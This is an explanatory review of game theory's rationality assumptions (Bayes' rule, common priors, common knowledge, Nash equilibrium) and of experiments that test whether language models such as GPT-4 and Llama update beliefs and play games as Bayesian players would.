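# Do language models meet game theory's rationality assumptions? Bayesian updating, common priors and common knowledge in strategic experiments

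## What game theory assumes about players, and why one move tests several assumptions at once

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. The participants, called players, have traditionally been intelligent and rational individuals, but biologists also apply the theory to organisms that do not think, and computer scientists apply it to artificial agents (Bonanno, 2015). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are among the newest players. They learn to continue text by training on very large collections of writing. Nobody builds the theory's assumptions into them, so only analysis and experiment can show whether their choices fit them.

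Three assumptions matter most here: players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, start from the same probabilities (a common prior), and have common knowledge of the game and of one another's rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. A player can meet one assumption and fail the others, so each needs its own definition and, ideally, its own test.

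### A game, a best response and an equilibrium

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses a game in which Rowena picks a row and Colin picks a column. Each chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, Rowena's payoff comes first and Colin's second.

| | Colin: A | Colin: B |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Rowena: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

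A payoff expresses how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. It need not track money.

Suppose Rowena believes Colin will choose A with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is then 2*p* from A and 1 − *p* from B, so A is better whenever *p* is above one third. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given her belief about what the others will do. Game theorists call a player rational if she chooses a best response to her belief, even if that belief is inaccurate.

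A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two obvious equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. In a third, each player chooses A with probability one third. Against such an opponent, A and B each have an expected payoff of two thirds of a point, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. A strategy that assigns probabilities to actions is called a mixed strategy. The probabilities can mean that a player really randomises. Aumann and Brandenburger instead assume that she makes a definite choice, and read the probabilities as what the other player expects of her.

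Rational players can fail to play any of the three equilibria. If Rowena thinks Colin is equally likely to choose A or B, she should choose A, because her expected payoff is 1 from A and 0.5 from B. If Colin thinks there is only a 20% chance that Rowena will choose A, he should choose B, because his expected payoff is 0.8 from B and 0.4 from A. Both then get nothing, even though each chose the best action given their beliefs.

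### Updating a belief

Where beliefs come from is the business of Bayes' rule. The probability a player holds before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the one she holds afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a player's prior probability that a claim is true is 0.5, and she receives a signal that reports correctly 80% of the time whether it is true. Her prior odds are 1 to 1. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so her posterior odds are 4 to 1 and her posterior probability is 0.8. A "no" instead would lower her probability to 0.2. A second, independent "yes" after the first "yes" would raise her odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

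Before the signal arrives, she expects "yes" and "no" with equal probability, so her expected posterior is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.5. A Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior, which is called the martingale property. It holds even when the two possible updates differ in size. With a prior of 0.9, the same signal raises her belief to about 0.97 or lowers it to about 0.69, but she expects "yes" 74% of the time, so the average is still 0.9. If a player could predict that new evidence would raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

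The property appeals to experimenters because it holds for any prior, but the average has to use the right probabilities for the evidence. Suppose the player holds a prior of 0.5 but the claim is true in 70% of the cases an experimenter gives her. She will see "yes" 62% of the time, and her posteriors will average about 0.57. An observer would record a steady upward drift even though she applied Bayes' rule perfectly to her mistaken prior.

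### Types and the common prior

The players in the A-or-B game know each other's payoffs, but in other games players often do not. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason that the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

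He solved this by gathering everything private about a player (costs, resources, information about others) into one object, the player's type. A lottery draws the types before play starts. Each player sees only her own type, but all players know the lottery's probabilities. This shared distribution is the common prior, and players' beliefs at every level follow from it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two firms each have low or high costs, and the lottery makes both low with probability 0.4, both high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm that learns its own costs are low then assigns a probability of 0.8 to its rival having low costs too, while a high-cost firm assigns this a probability of 0.2. The same four numbers also determine what each firm believes about its rival's beliefs, and so on at every further level. For example, a low-cost firm assigns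 a probability of 0.8 to facing a rival who thinks the firm's costs are probably low, and 0.2 to facing one who thinks they are probably high.

The common prior is a strong assumption. Bayes' rule determines how a player moves from a prior to a posterior, but not where the prior comes from, so two players can both update correctly from different priors. Harsanyi's argument for a common prior, as Aumann later summarised it, was that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects that the standard defence of the assumption is purely formal and that it is hard to say what the assumption means for actual players. Harsanyi himself extended his theory to players whose beliefs fit no common prior. For the study of language models, it is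 therefore important to distinguish a failure to share a prior from a failure to update.

### Knowledge and common knowledge

The usual definition of knowledge in this field comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). A player's information divides all possible states of the world into groups, which together form a partition. She can tell which group contains the true state, but she cannot tell the states within that group apart. She knows a fact if it is true in every state in that group.

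An example in Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) can be restated as a hidden die roll. The first player learns only whether the roll is 1–3, 4–5 or 6. The second learns only whether it is 1–2, 3–4, 5 or 6. The event of interest is a roll of at least 3.

If the roll is 4, both players know the fact, but the second does not know that the first knows it. The second cannot rule out a 3, and on a 3 the first would have seen "1–3" and would not know the fact. If the roll is 5, both know the fact and both know that both know it. The chain stops there because the first player cannot rule out a 4, in which case the second would not know that the first knows. The chain continues without end only on a 6, because both players see the 6 and both know that the other sees it.

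Aumann's general definition captures this without infinite lists. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true state by a series of steps, where each step links two states that one of the players cannot tell apart. If the roll is 4 or 5, these steps lead through 3 to 1 and 2, where the fact is false, so it is not common knowledge. An everyday example of common knowledge is a public event that two people watch while seeing each other watch it.

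A chain that stops after *n* steps is shared knowledge of order *n*, so a roll of 5 gives order 2 in the example. Sometimes even a long finite chain is not enough. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this with a game about lost e-mails in which no finite number of confirmations has the effect of common knowledge. Aumann used the definition to prove that players with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors.

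### From rational players to equilibrium

The rationality assumption can be any of three claims, each stronger than the last: that a player is rational, that she also knows the others are rational, or that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. The game below, taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) with the actions relabelled, shows how these claims differ.

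| | Colin: L | Colin: M | Colin: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena: X | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rowena: Y | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Rowena: Z | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

If Colin is rational, he will never choose R, because L gives him a higher payoff whatever Rowena does. In game theory terms, L strictly dominates R. Rowena's Z gives her 4 against R and nothing otherwise, so it is a best response if she thinks R is likely enough. She could therefore be rational and still choose Z, if she doubts Colin's rationality or does not know his payoffs. Her rationality rules out Z only if she also knows that he is rational and what his payoffs are.

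In larger games the deletions can go on for many rounds, each requiring one more layer of knowledge about the other players. Common belief in rationality (belief with probability 1, at every layer) justifies all of these rounds but no further deletions, so it does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Here it leaves four combinations, including X with M, where each player gets a payoff of 1 and either would gain by switching. In the A-or-B game it removes nothing, since neither action is dominated.

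Aumann and Brandenburger proved that players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. This is close to a restatement of the definition, but it doesn't require players to know that anyone else is rational. Nor does it require common knowledge of the game, the players' rationality or their strategies, though many game theorists had supposed that some such common knowledge was needed. In one of the article's examples, a case of the A-or-B game, both players choose B and correctly expect the other to do the same, even though Rowena gives probability one half to Colin being a type who chooses against his own interest.

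Players usually do not know each other's choices and can only assign probabilities to them, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. They show that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. Neither needs to know that the other knows these things. Suppose Colin assigns some probability to Rowena choosing A. He knows that she is rational, knows her payoffs and knows what she expects of him, so A must be a best response to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to Rowena's conjecture about Colin. Each conjecture therefore gives probability only to best responses to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

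Games with three or more players also require a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and each expects the other to choose either with equal probability. A third player, Matt, can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. If the choices are independent, the bet is worth 1.5 and he should refuse it. But Matt believes that the choices match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25, so he takes it. All three players are rational, and their rationality and conjectures are common knowledge. Any two of them agree about what the third will do. Their beliefs still fail to form an equilibrium because the players do not have a common prior.

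These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also happen to reach an equilibrium without knowing much. So playing an equilibrium doesn't show that two language models have common knowledge of rationality, and two models that miss one may be perfectly rational but not know what the other expects.

### Two-thirds of the average

In one game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and answers 33.3. If she expects everyone else to reason like that, she answers 22.2, and if she expects them to answer 22.2, she answers 14.8. Each further step lowers the answer by a third, so the answers approach 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the Nash equilibrium, because 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. Level-k experiments use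 these steps to estimate how far ahead a player reasons.

That sequence depends on the guess that an unthinking crowd averages 50. A second sequence needs no such guess. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no rational player goes higher. A player who knows that the others are rational stays at or below 44.4. If she also knows that they know this about one another, her ceiling is 29.6, and one more layer brings it to 19.8. Common knowledge of rationality brings it to 0. (Both sequences are exact if the group is large and players lose money with the squared distance between their number and the target. If only the closest number earns anything, a player can sometimes win with a number well away from the target.)

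Suppose a player answers 20, which is the best response if she expects an average of 30. If the average is 30, she hits the target exactly, while the equilibrium answer of 0 misses by 20. Her answer counts against common knowledge of rationality, which would have required 0, but not against her own rationality. It is also compatible with two layers of knowledge about others' rationality, since 20 lies below the third ceiling and just above the fourth.

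### What a single move mixes together

The example is a case of joint testing, because game theory derives the prediction of 0 from several assumptions together. An answer other than 0 shows only that at least one of them is false. This difficulty is older than language models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats whether the theory is testable at all as one of the two main philosophical issues it raises. Language models make the difficulty worse, partly because of how researchers turn them into players.

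To test a model, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the rules and payoffs and asks for a choice, then reads the choice from the reply. The opponent may be another copy of the same model, a different model, a fixed program or a description of one. A model usually picks each word or word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different choices, and researchers repeat it tens or hundreds of times. Each repetition normally starts with no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt includes them. The payoffs are only numbers in the prompt, and the model doesn't receive or lose anything.

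Players' goals are therefore the first thing in doubt. Bonanno gives the example of a television game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, she takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. A contestant who cares only about her own money should steal, since stealing never earns her less than splitting. But one who prefers the even split to winning everything should split if she expects the other to do so. A language model trained to be helpful and fair may choose more like the second contestant. A researcher who scores its choices by the money in the prompt would then mistake a difference in goals for an error in reasoning.

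A player could answer 20 in the two-thirds game for several reasons. She may have misunderstood the game, thinking the range is 0 to 60. If she also thinks the others choose at random, she expects an average of 30 and answers 20. She may have understood the game and hold a particular belief about the others, as above. Or she may expect an average of 45, intend to answer 30, and get the multiplication wrong. A language model's answer can also vary between samples, so 20 may be one result from a spread that includes 33 and 0. An answer of exactly 0 is no easier to interpret, because it could come from many layers of reasoning about the other players or from a well-known answer in the training text.

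Repeating the prompt helps with only the last of these problems. Suppose a model plays the A-or-B game a hundred times and chooses A in 80 of them. A player with a fixed belief should choose A every time or B every time, unless the belief is exactly one third. The 20 choices of B might mean that the model's belief differs from run to run, that its belief is stable but its choice is noisy, or that it is randomising on purpose, and an observer can't tell which from the choices alone. Even if a player always chooses B, an observer who trusts the payoffs learns only that she gives A a probability of at most one third.

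Experimenters can test some of these assumptions separately. They can ask for a player's belief as well as her move, and check whether the move is a best response to that belief. They can tell the model exactly how the opponent will behave, which leaves less room for private beliefs about others. They can also offer a strictly dominated action. An action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the others makes it a best response, so a player who chooses one fails the test of rationality whatever she believes, provided the payoffs describe her goals and she understands the game.

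This last test has an exception that matters for language models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation is strictly dominated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The argument against cooperating depends on a player regarding the other's choice as independent of her own. If she believes instead that the other will match whatever she does, cooperation is worth 3 to her and defection 1. That belief would usually be odd for two people in separate rooms, but it is much less odd for two copies of one model that have received the same prompt.

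## Mathematical arguments that language models act as Bayesian players

A single move reveals little about a player's beliefs, so some researchers start from how language models learn instead. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word must infer what kind of text it is processing, and that a good predictor follows Bayes' rule in doing so. If they are right, a model in a game might infer an opponent's strategy from past moves in the same way.

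Suppose the training text contains two equally common kinds of document, and every line in both begins with a person's name. In the first kind, 80% of lines then give a nationality and 20% an occupation. In the second kind, the percentages are reversed. A model that has learned these frequencies gives a nationality on the first line a probability of 0.5. If one appears, the odds that this is the first kind of document rise to 4 to 1, and the probability of a nationality on the next line is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A second nationality raises it to about 0.76. The model was never taught Bayes' rule, but no predictor can do better on this text than a Bayesian whose prior is the frequency of each kind of document. A model that predicts perfectly must therefore give the same probabilities as the Bayesian, however it computes them.

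Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theorem about in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. In their opening example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reads that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They call the hidden cause of a document its concept (here, the format of a short biography). A prediction is then an average over concepts:

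P(next words | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next words | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each training document comes from a single concept, which sets the probabilities of a simple random process called a hidden Markov model. The language model reproduces the probabilities of the training text exactly. The concept behind the prompt occurs in the training text, and the examples distinguish it well enough from other concepts. This last condition is hard to meet because prompts differ from ordinary text. A biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that if each example carries enough information to outweigh the misleading effect of such jumps, every wrong concept loses weight exponentially as examples accumulate. The model's top answer then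 becomes the best possible one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model assigns the right probabilities to the answers, which a player would need to weigh one action against another.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the prompt followed a concept that was missing from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%.

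The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes how later theorists relaxed several of these assumptions. Other researchers generated their own data, so they knew the correct posterior and could compare exact Bayesian answers with those of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on artificial regression problems reproduced the Bayesian predictions. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar experiments by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often stayed close to standard Bayesian methods even on data unlike their training data. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites earlier work that found departures from Bayes' rule outside the families of problems used in training.

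All of these networks learned a narrow task with a prior specified by the researchers. Nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that an apparent match there could therefore also come from learned shortcuts or memorised patterns.

### Testing predictions against one another

The martingale property lets researchers test a model without knowing the correct posterior. Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 3 heads in 8 flips. Her probability of heads on the next flip is 0.40. If she imagines that flip landing heads, her probability of heads on the following flip is 0.45, and if she imagines tails, it is 0.36. Weighted by her probabilities of heads and tails on the next flip, these two forecasts still average 0.40. Imagined flips contain no new information, so on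 average they shouldn't change her forecast.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They showed each model 50 flips of a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had the model continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), every model tested departed clearly from Bayesian behaviour in the main setting except GPT-3.5, which did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed the test on a made-up medical task, in which they predicted disease in patients with or without a symptom. Falck and colleagues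 concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad. Their test assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter, and a Bayesian who suspects that the coin changes over time would fail it. Any model that writes one word at a time defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, and its next-word probabilities are that distribution conditioned on the words so far. The failures therefore show that the models did not treat the flips as draws from one unknown coin. Small slips also add up over long sequences. If the chance of a slip at each flip is 1%, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues mostly kept the sequences short for this reason.

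Satisfying the martingale property would not prove much either, because a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever it has seen does so without learning anything. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models became more certain as they saw more flips. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 did so more slowly than a Bayesian would.

Coin flips are also far from how people use language models. The Martingale Score, a later measure, applies the same principle to the beliefs that models state while reasoning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the principle to multiple-choice questions. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same question many times in a row, drawing each answer from the model's own probabilities and recording the exact probability of each option at every step. A model that is coherent in this sense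 would keep the same average probabilities throughout the list, but these models' averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the drift. One was to begin the list with up to five "seed" answers, which the model had given when asked the question normally. The other was fine-tuning, further training that pushed the model's early probabilities towards its later ones. They plot the size of the drift rather than stating it as a number. Fine-tuning reduced it substantially in both models and on all three sets of questions. Seed answers also reduced it, and combining the two methods reduced it most.

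More stable beliefs were not always better. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama's most frequent answer in lists without seeds was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Five seeds raised the lists' accuracy to 78% as well, but made the probabilities less well calibrated. The drift may also partly reflect how well a model can imitate random draws, which is a different skill from holding a steady belief.

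### From learning to equilibrium

None of this work involves an opponent. The link to games comes from a theorem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. They considered players who play the same game repeatedly and see all past moves. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer showed that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to everything that can actually happen.

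*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this result to language models. "Zero-shot" means without extra training in strategy. Because models choose their words partly at random, Kang assumes that a player draws one opponent strategy at random from her posterior and plays a best response to it, rather than always playing a best response to her posterior as a whole.

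The players don't need a common prior. One player may start by giving her opponent's true strategy a probability of 90%, while the other gives his opponent's only 0.1%. If each round's evidence favours the truth by 2 to 1, ten rounds raise the 0.1% to about even odds. Aumann and Brandenburger needed a common prior for games with three or more players, but here long observation takes its place. The proof doesn't require common knowledge of rationality either. Kang's basic version assumes the payoffs are common knowledge, while a second version lets players learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

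The proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem, under which a grain of truth guarantees that each player's forecasts of future play become accurate along the history that actually unfolds. A player may still not know her opponent's strategy. For example, if nobody has ever defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, she can correctly forecast more cooperation without knowing whether her opponent would punish a defection.

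Kang scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and shows that a player who responds to a single sampled strategy loses at most the probability that two independent draws from her posterior would differ. If she puts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two strategies, this bound is 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. For the loss to vanish, Kang assumes that the player considers a finite menu of opponent strategies that includes the true one. Her posterior must also eventually concentrate on strategies that would give her the same payoffs as the true one, whatever she does next. This condition is stronger than accurate forecasting because it also covers how the opponent would react to moves she never makes. The player must also carry out the plan she has chosen.

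At this point each player is nearly best-responding to a forecast that is nearly right about actual play. Her beliefs about untried moves may still be wrong, so the players' real strategies need not form an equilibrium. Kang's last step, which builds on work by Thomas Norman, constructs different strategies that produce the same play. Under these strategies, if a player deviates, the others react as she expected. She had already judged deviating not worthwhile, so the constructed strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium (small errors in the forecasts make the match slightly less exact). Under the theorem, play will therefore eventually look like near-equilibrium play, but there is no limit on how many rounds this takes.

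The theorem excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. In these games, learning and best-responding can conflict because opponents can beat a player they can predict.

### What the simulations tested

Kang paired copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five simulated repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a market in which a seller can pass off bad goods as good ones. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

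Kang compared three procedures. In the first, direct choice, the model picked an action with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then acted. The third implements the theory. The model named an opponent strategy from a menu, and a planning procedure simulated possible replies and selected the one with the highest value. The table shows how often play matched either of two targets, as a range across the five games.

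| Procedure | Any equilibrium play | Cooperative play described in the prompt | Any equilibrium play, payoffs hidden | Described cooperative play, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| Sample a strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

The target "any equilibrium play" is easy to meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as success, so a model could succeed by repeating the one-shot equilibrium without learning anything about its opponent. The cooperative target is harder, but the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore reads the result as evidence of "target-path implementation conditional on favorable beliefs". It shows that the model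 and its planner can stay on a cooperative path once they have a good hypothesis about the opponent, but it does not show whether the model would find that hypothesis by itself. Both copies also had the same training and instructions, so the simulations did not test whether players with different priors converge.

### Where the argument needs evidence

The theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, but several of these are empirical claims about language models: that they update by Bayes' rule, that their priors contain a grain of truth, and that they respond well to the strategy they have inferred. Kang relies on research into in-context learning for the first claim, but cites Falck and colleagues as finding that models behave as Bayesian learners, when they concluded the opposite.

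The second premise can easily fail. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds, so a strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a player considers only two opponent strategies, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. Her opponent actually alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. After the first cooperation, her odds move to 9 to 1 in favour of the cooperative strategy, so she expects cooperation in the next round with probability 0.82. The opponent defects, and her odds return to even. This cycle repeats forever, so in every second round she assigns probability 0.82 to the wrong move.

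This player's prior gives every finite series of moves some probability, but it still lacks a grain of truth because both strategies in her prior rule out the even split between cooperation and defection that alternation produces in the long run. Language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, but this example shows that doing so is not enough to satisfy the assumption.

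This condition is even harder to satisfy for both players at once, since each prior must allow for a strategy that depends on the other player's beliefs. John Nachbar showed that the requirements can contradict each other if players must learn and best-respond after every possible history. Kang follows Norman in requiring players to do so only along the history that actually occurs.

Kang argues that the approach still applies to an opponent who learns. Although her behaviour keeps changing, her prior, her way of updating and her way of choosing are fixed from the start, so together they make up one unchanging rule from histories to actions. This is mathematically correct, but that rule can be far more complicated than the bias of a coin, and it may not be on any short list of candidate rules.

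Tests with coins cannot show that a model would learn an opponent's rule. If a player alternates between cooperating and defecting against an opponent who copies her previous move, the opponent cooperates half the time. A model that only counts past moves would give cooperation a probability of about 0.5 in each round, as it would for a fair coin, although anyone who knew the rule could predict every move. Counting works for a coin because the order of the flips carries no information, but with an opponent who adapts, most of the information is in the order of the moves. The player's own moves also determine what she sees. Finally, a model whose updates weaken over a long game, as some models' do, may stop learning before its forecasts become accurate.

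## Updating experiments with one decision maker

When an opponent adapts, it is hard to work out what a player should learn from each of the opponent's moves. Many experimenters therefore remove the opponent and set a statistical problem with a known answer. The classic version uses two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A carry the letter N, as do half of those in urn B. The experimenter rolls a die to pick an urn, then draws six balls from that urn with replacement. The player knows which rolls select which urn, sees the six balls, and must say which urn they probably came from.

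Suppose four of the six balls are Ns. Any particular sequence with four Ns has a probability of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)², or 0.0219, if the urn is A, and (1/2)⁶, or 0.0156, if it is B. The likelihood ratio is 1.40. If the die gave each urn an even chance, the posterior probability of A is 0.58, and the player should choose A. If the die gave A only a one-in-three chance, the posterior odds of A are 0.5 × 1.40, or 0.70. That is a probability of 0.41, so she should choose B.

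A player who ignores the prior still arrives at 0.58 and picks the wrong urn. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. It is tempting here because four Ns out of six is exactly the mix in urn A. The opposite mistake, giving the prior too much weight compared with the evidence, is called conservatism.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

The economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether gave this task to students in the 1990s. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the students' choices and gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of OpenAI models. Urn A had a prior probability of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7. The models could reason in writing before they chose.

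A choice of urn does not reveal a belief, so Mu and colleagues estimated beliefs from many choices. Their "structural logit" model assumes that a player perceives these odds:

log odds of A = b₀ + b₁ × log likelihood ratio + b₂ × log prior odds

For a Bayesian, b₀ is 0 and both weights are 1. Base-rate neglect means that b₁ is larger than b₂, and conservatism means the reverse. The player then makes a quantal response, a noisy choice in which they are more likely, but not certain, to pick the urn that seems better. In the example with a prior of one-third, a player with no noise and no leaning towards either urn (b₀ = 0) picks the wrong urn if b₁ is more than about twice b₂.

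Mu and colleagues point out that choices reveal a good deal about how players balance the prior against the evidence, but little about how strong their beliefs are. A player who gives both a weight of 0.01 hardly moves from a probability of one half, but without noise she always chooses the same urn as a Bayesian, because shrinking the log odds does not change their sign. To observe beliefs directly, Mu and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which players report a probability under a payment rule that rewards honesty.

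They measured performance by efficiency, which is a player's chance of picking the correct urn divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the Bayesian's. In the reporting task, they assumed a player would choose the urn she reported as more likely.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an urn: efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
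| Choosing an urn: accuracy | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Reporting a probability: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |

In a smaller test, o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, reached an efficiency close to 100%.

These efficiencies overstate performance. If the four priors are equally common, a perfect Bayesian picks the correct urn only 70% of the time, so random guessing already has an efficiency of about 71%. A player who reads the balls correctly but ignores the prior reaches 95%, and one who follows only the prior reaches 92%. GPT-3.5 did worse than both. Its accuracy of 59% is also well below the 74% that ignoring the prior would give, so base-rate neglect cannot have been its only problem. For example, with four Ns and a prior of 0.6 or 0.7, the balls and the prior both favour A, but GPT-3.5 often chose B.

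The models' written reasoning helps explain this. Mu and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, grade 500 answers from each model, and they checked samples of its grading by hand. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in 82% of its answers and miscalculated the likelihoods in 70%. GPT-4 almost never ignored the prior, but it got the likelihoods wrong in 68% of answers and the posterior in 72%. Only 14% of its choices were wrong, because an incorrect posterior is often still on the correct side of one half. GPT-4o got the posterior wrong in 22% of answers and the choice in 9%. In one case it calculated the probability of urn A as 2,612,736/4,200,459 (0.62) but then chose B.

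GPT-4 set up the right calculation but made arithmetic errors, a different failure from GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4 misjudges an opponent in a game, the cause could also be an arithmetic error.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. GPT-4 gave the prior more weight than the balls when it chose an urn, but less weight when it reported a probability. Calling the model either conservative or prone to base-rate neglect would therefore be misleading. GPT-4o weighed the two almost equally in both tasks. The 79 students at the University of Wisconsin differed more from one another. Mu and colleagues estimate that 44% overweighted the balls, 24% overweighted the prior, and 32% balanced the two about correctly.

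### Evidence without stated probabilities

The urn prompt gives the prior and the contents of both urns, so a model only has to recognise a textbook problem and do the arithmetic. Most evidence comes without such numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes every number from the model itself.

Suppose a speaker says that she likes reading social observers, then starts to name her favourite author. The probabilities that a model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words give its posterior odds, and the probabilities it assigns without the remark about social observers give its prior odds. The experimenter also measures the probability that the model assigns to the remark after the speaker has named Austen and after she has named Shakespeare. The ratio of these two probabilities is the model's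 likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the change in log odds that Bayes' rule predicts. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between predicted and observed changes in log odds over many such cases.

Imran and colleagues calculated this coefficient from 6,460 cases for models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models had about 0.1 billion to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and had learned only to predict text, without later training to follow instructions. The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen model, and it rose with model size in almost every family.

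A correlation would be 1 even if every revision were a third as large as Bayes' rule requires, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of the observed changes against the predicted ones, which would be 1 under Bayes' rule. The slope was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in their main results. With a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.66, while a Bayesian would move to 0.8. Even in the best model, about a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction.

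Imran and colleagues do not know why the updates were too small, but they suspect it is because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names. The probability of a phrase also depends on style and word frequency, so it may be a poor measure of the belief a model would act on. The coefficient also compares a model's probabilities only with each other, so a model that assigned absurd probabilities to statements about Jane Austen's readers could still score 1.

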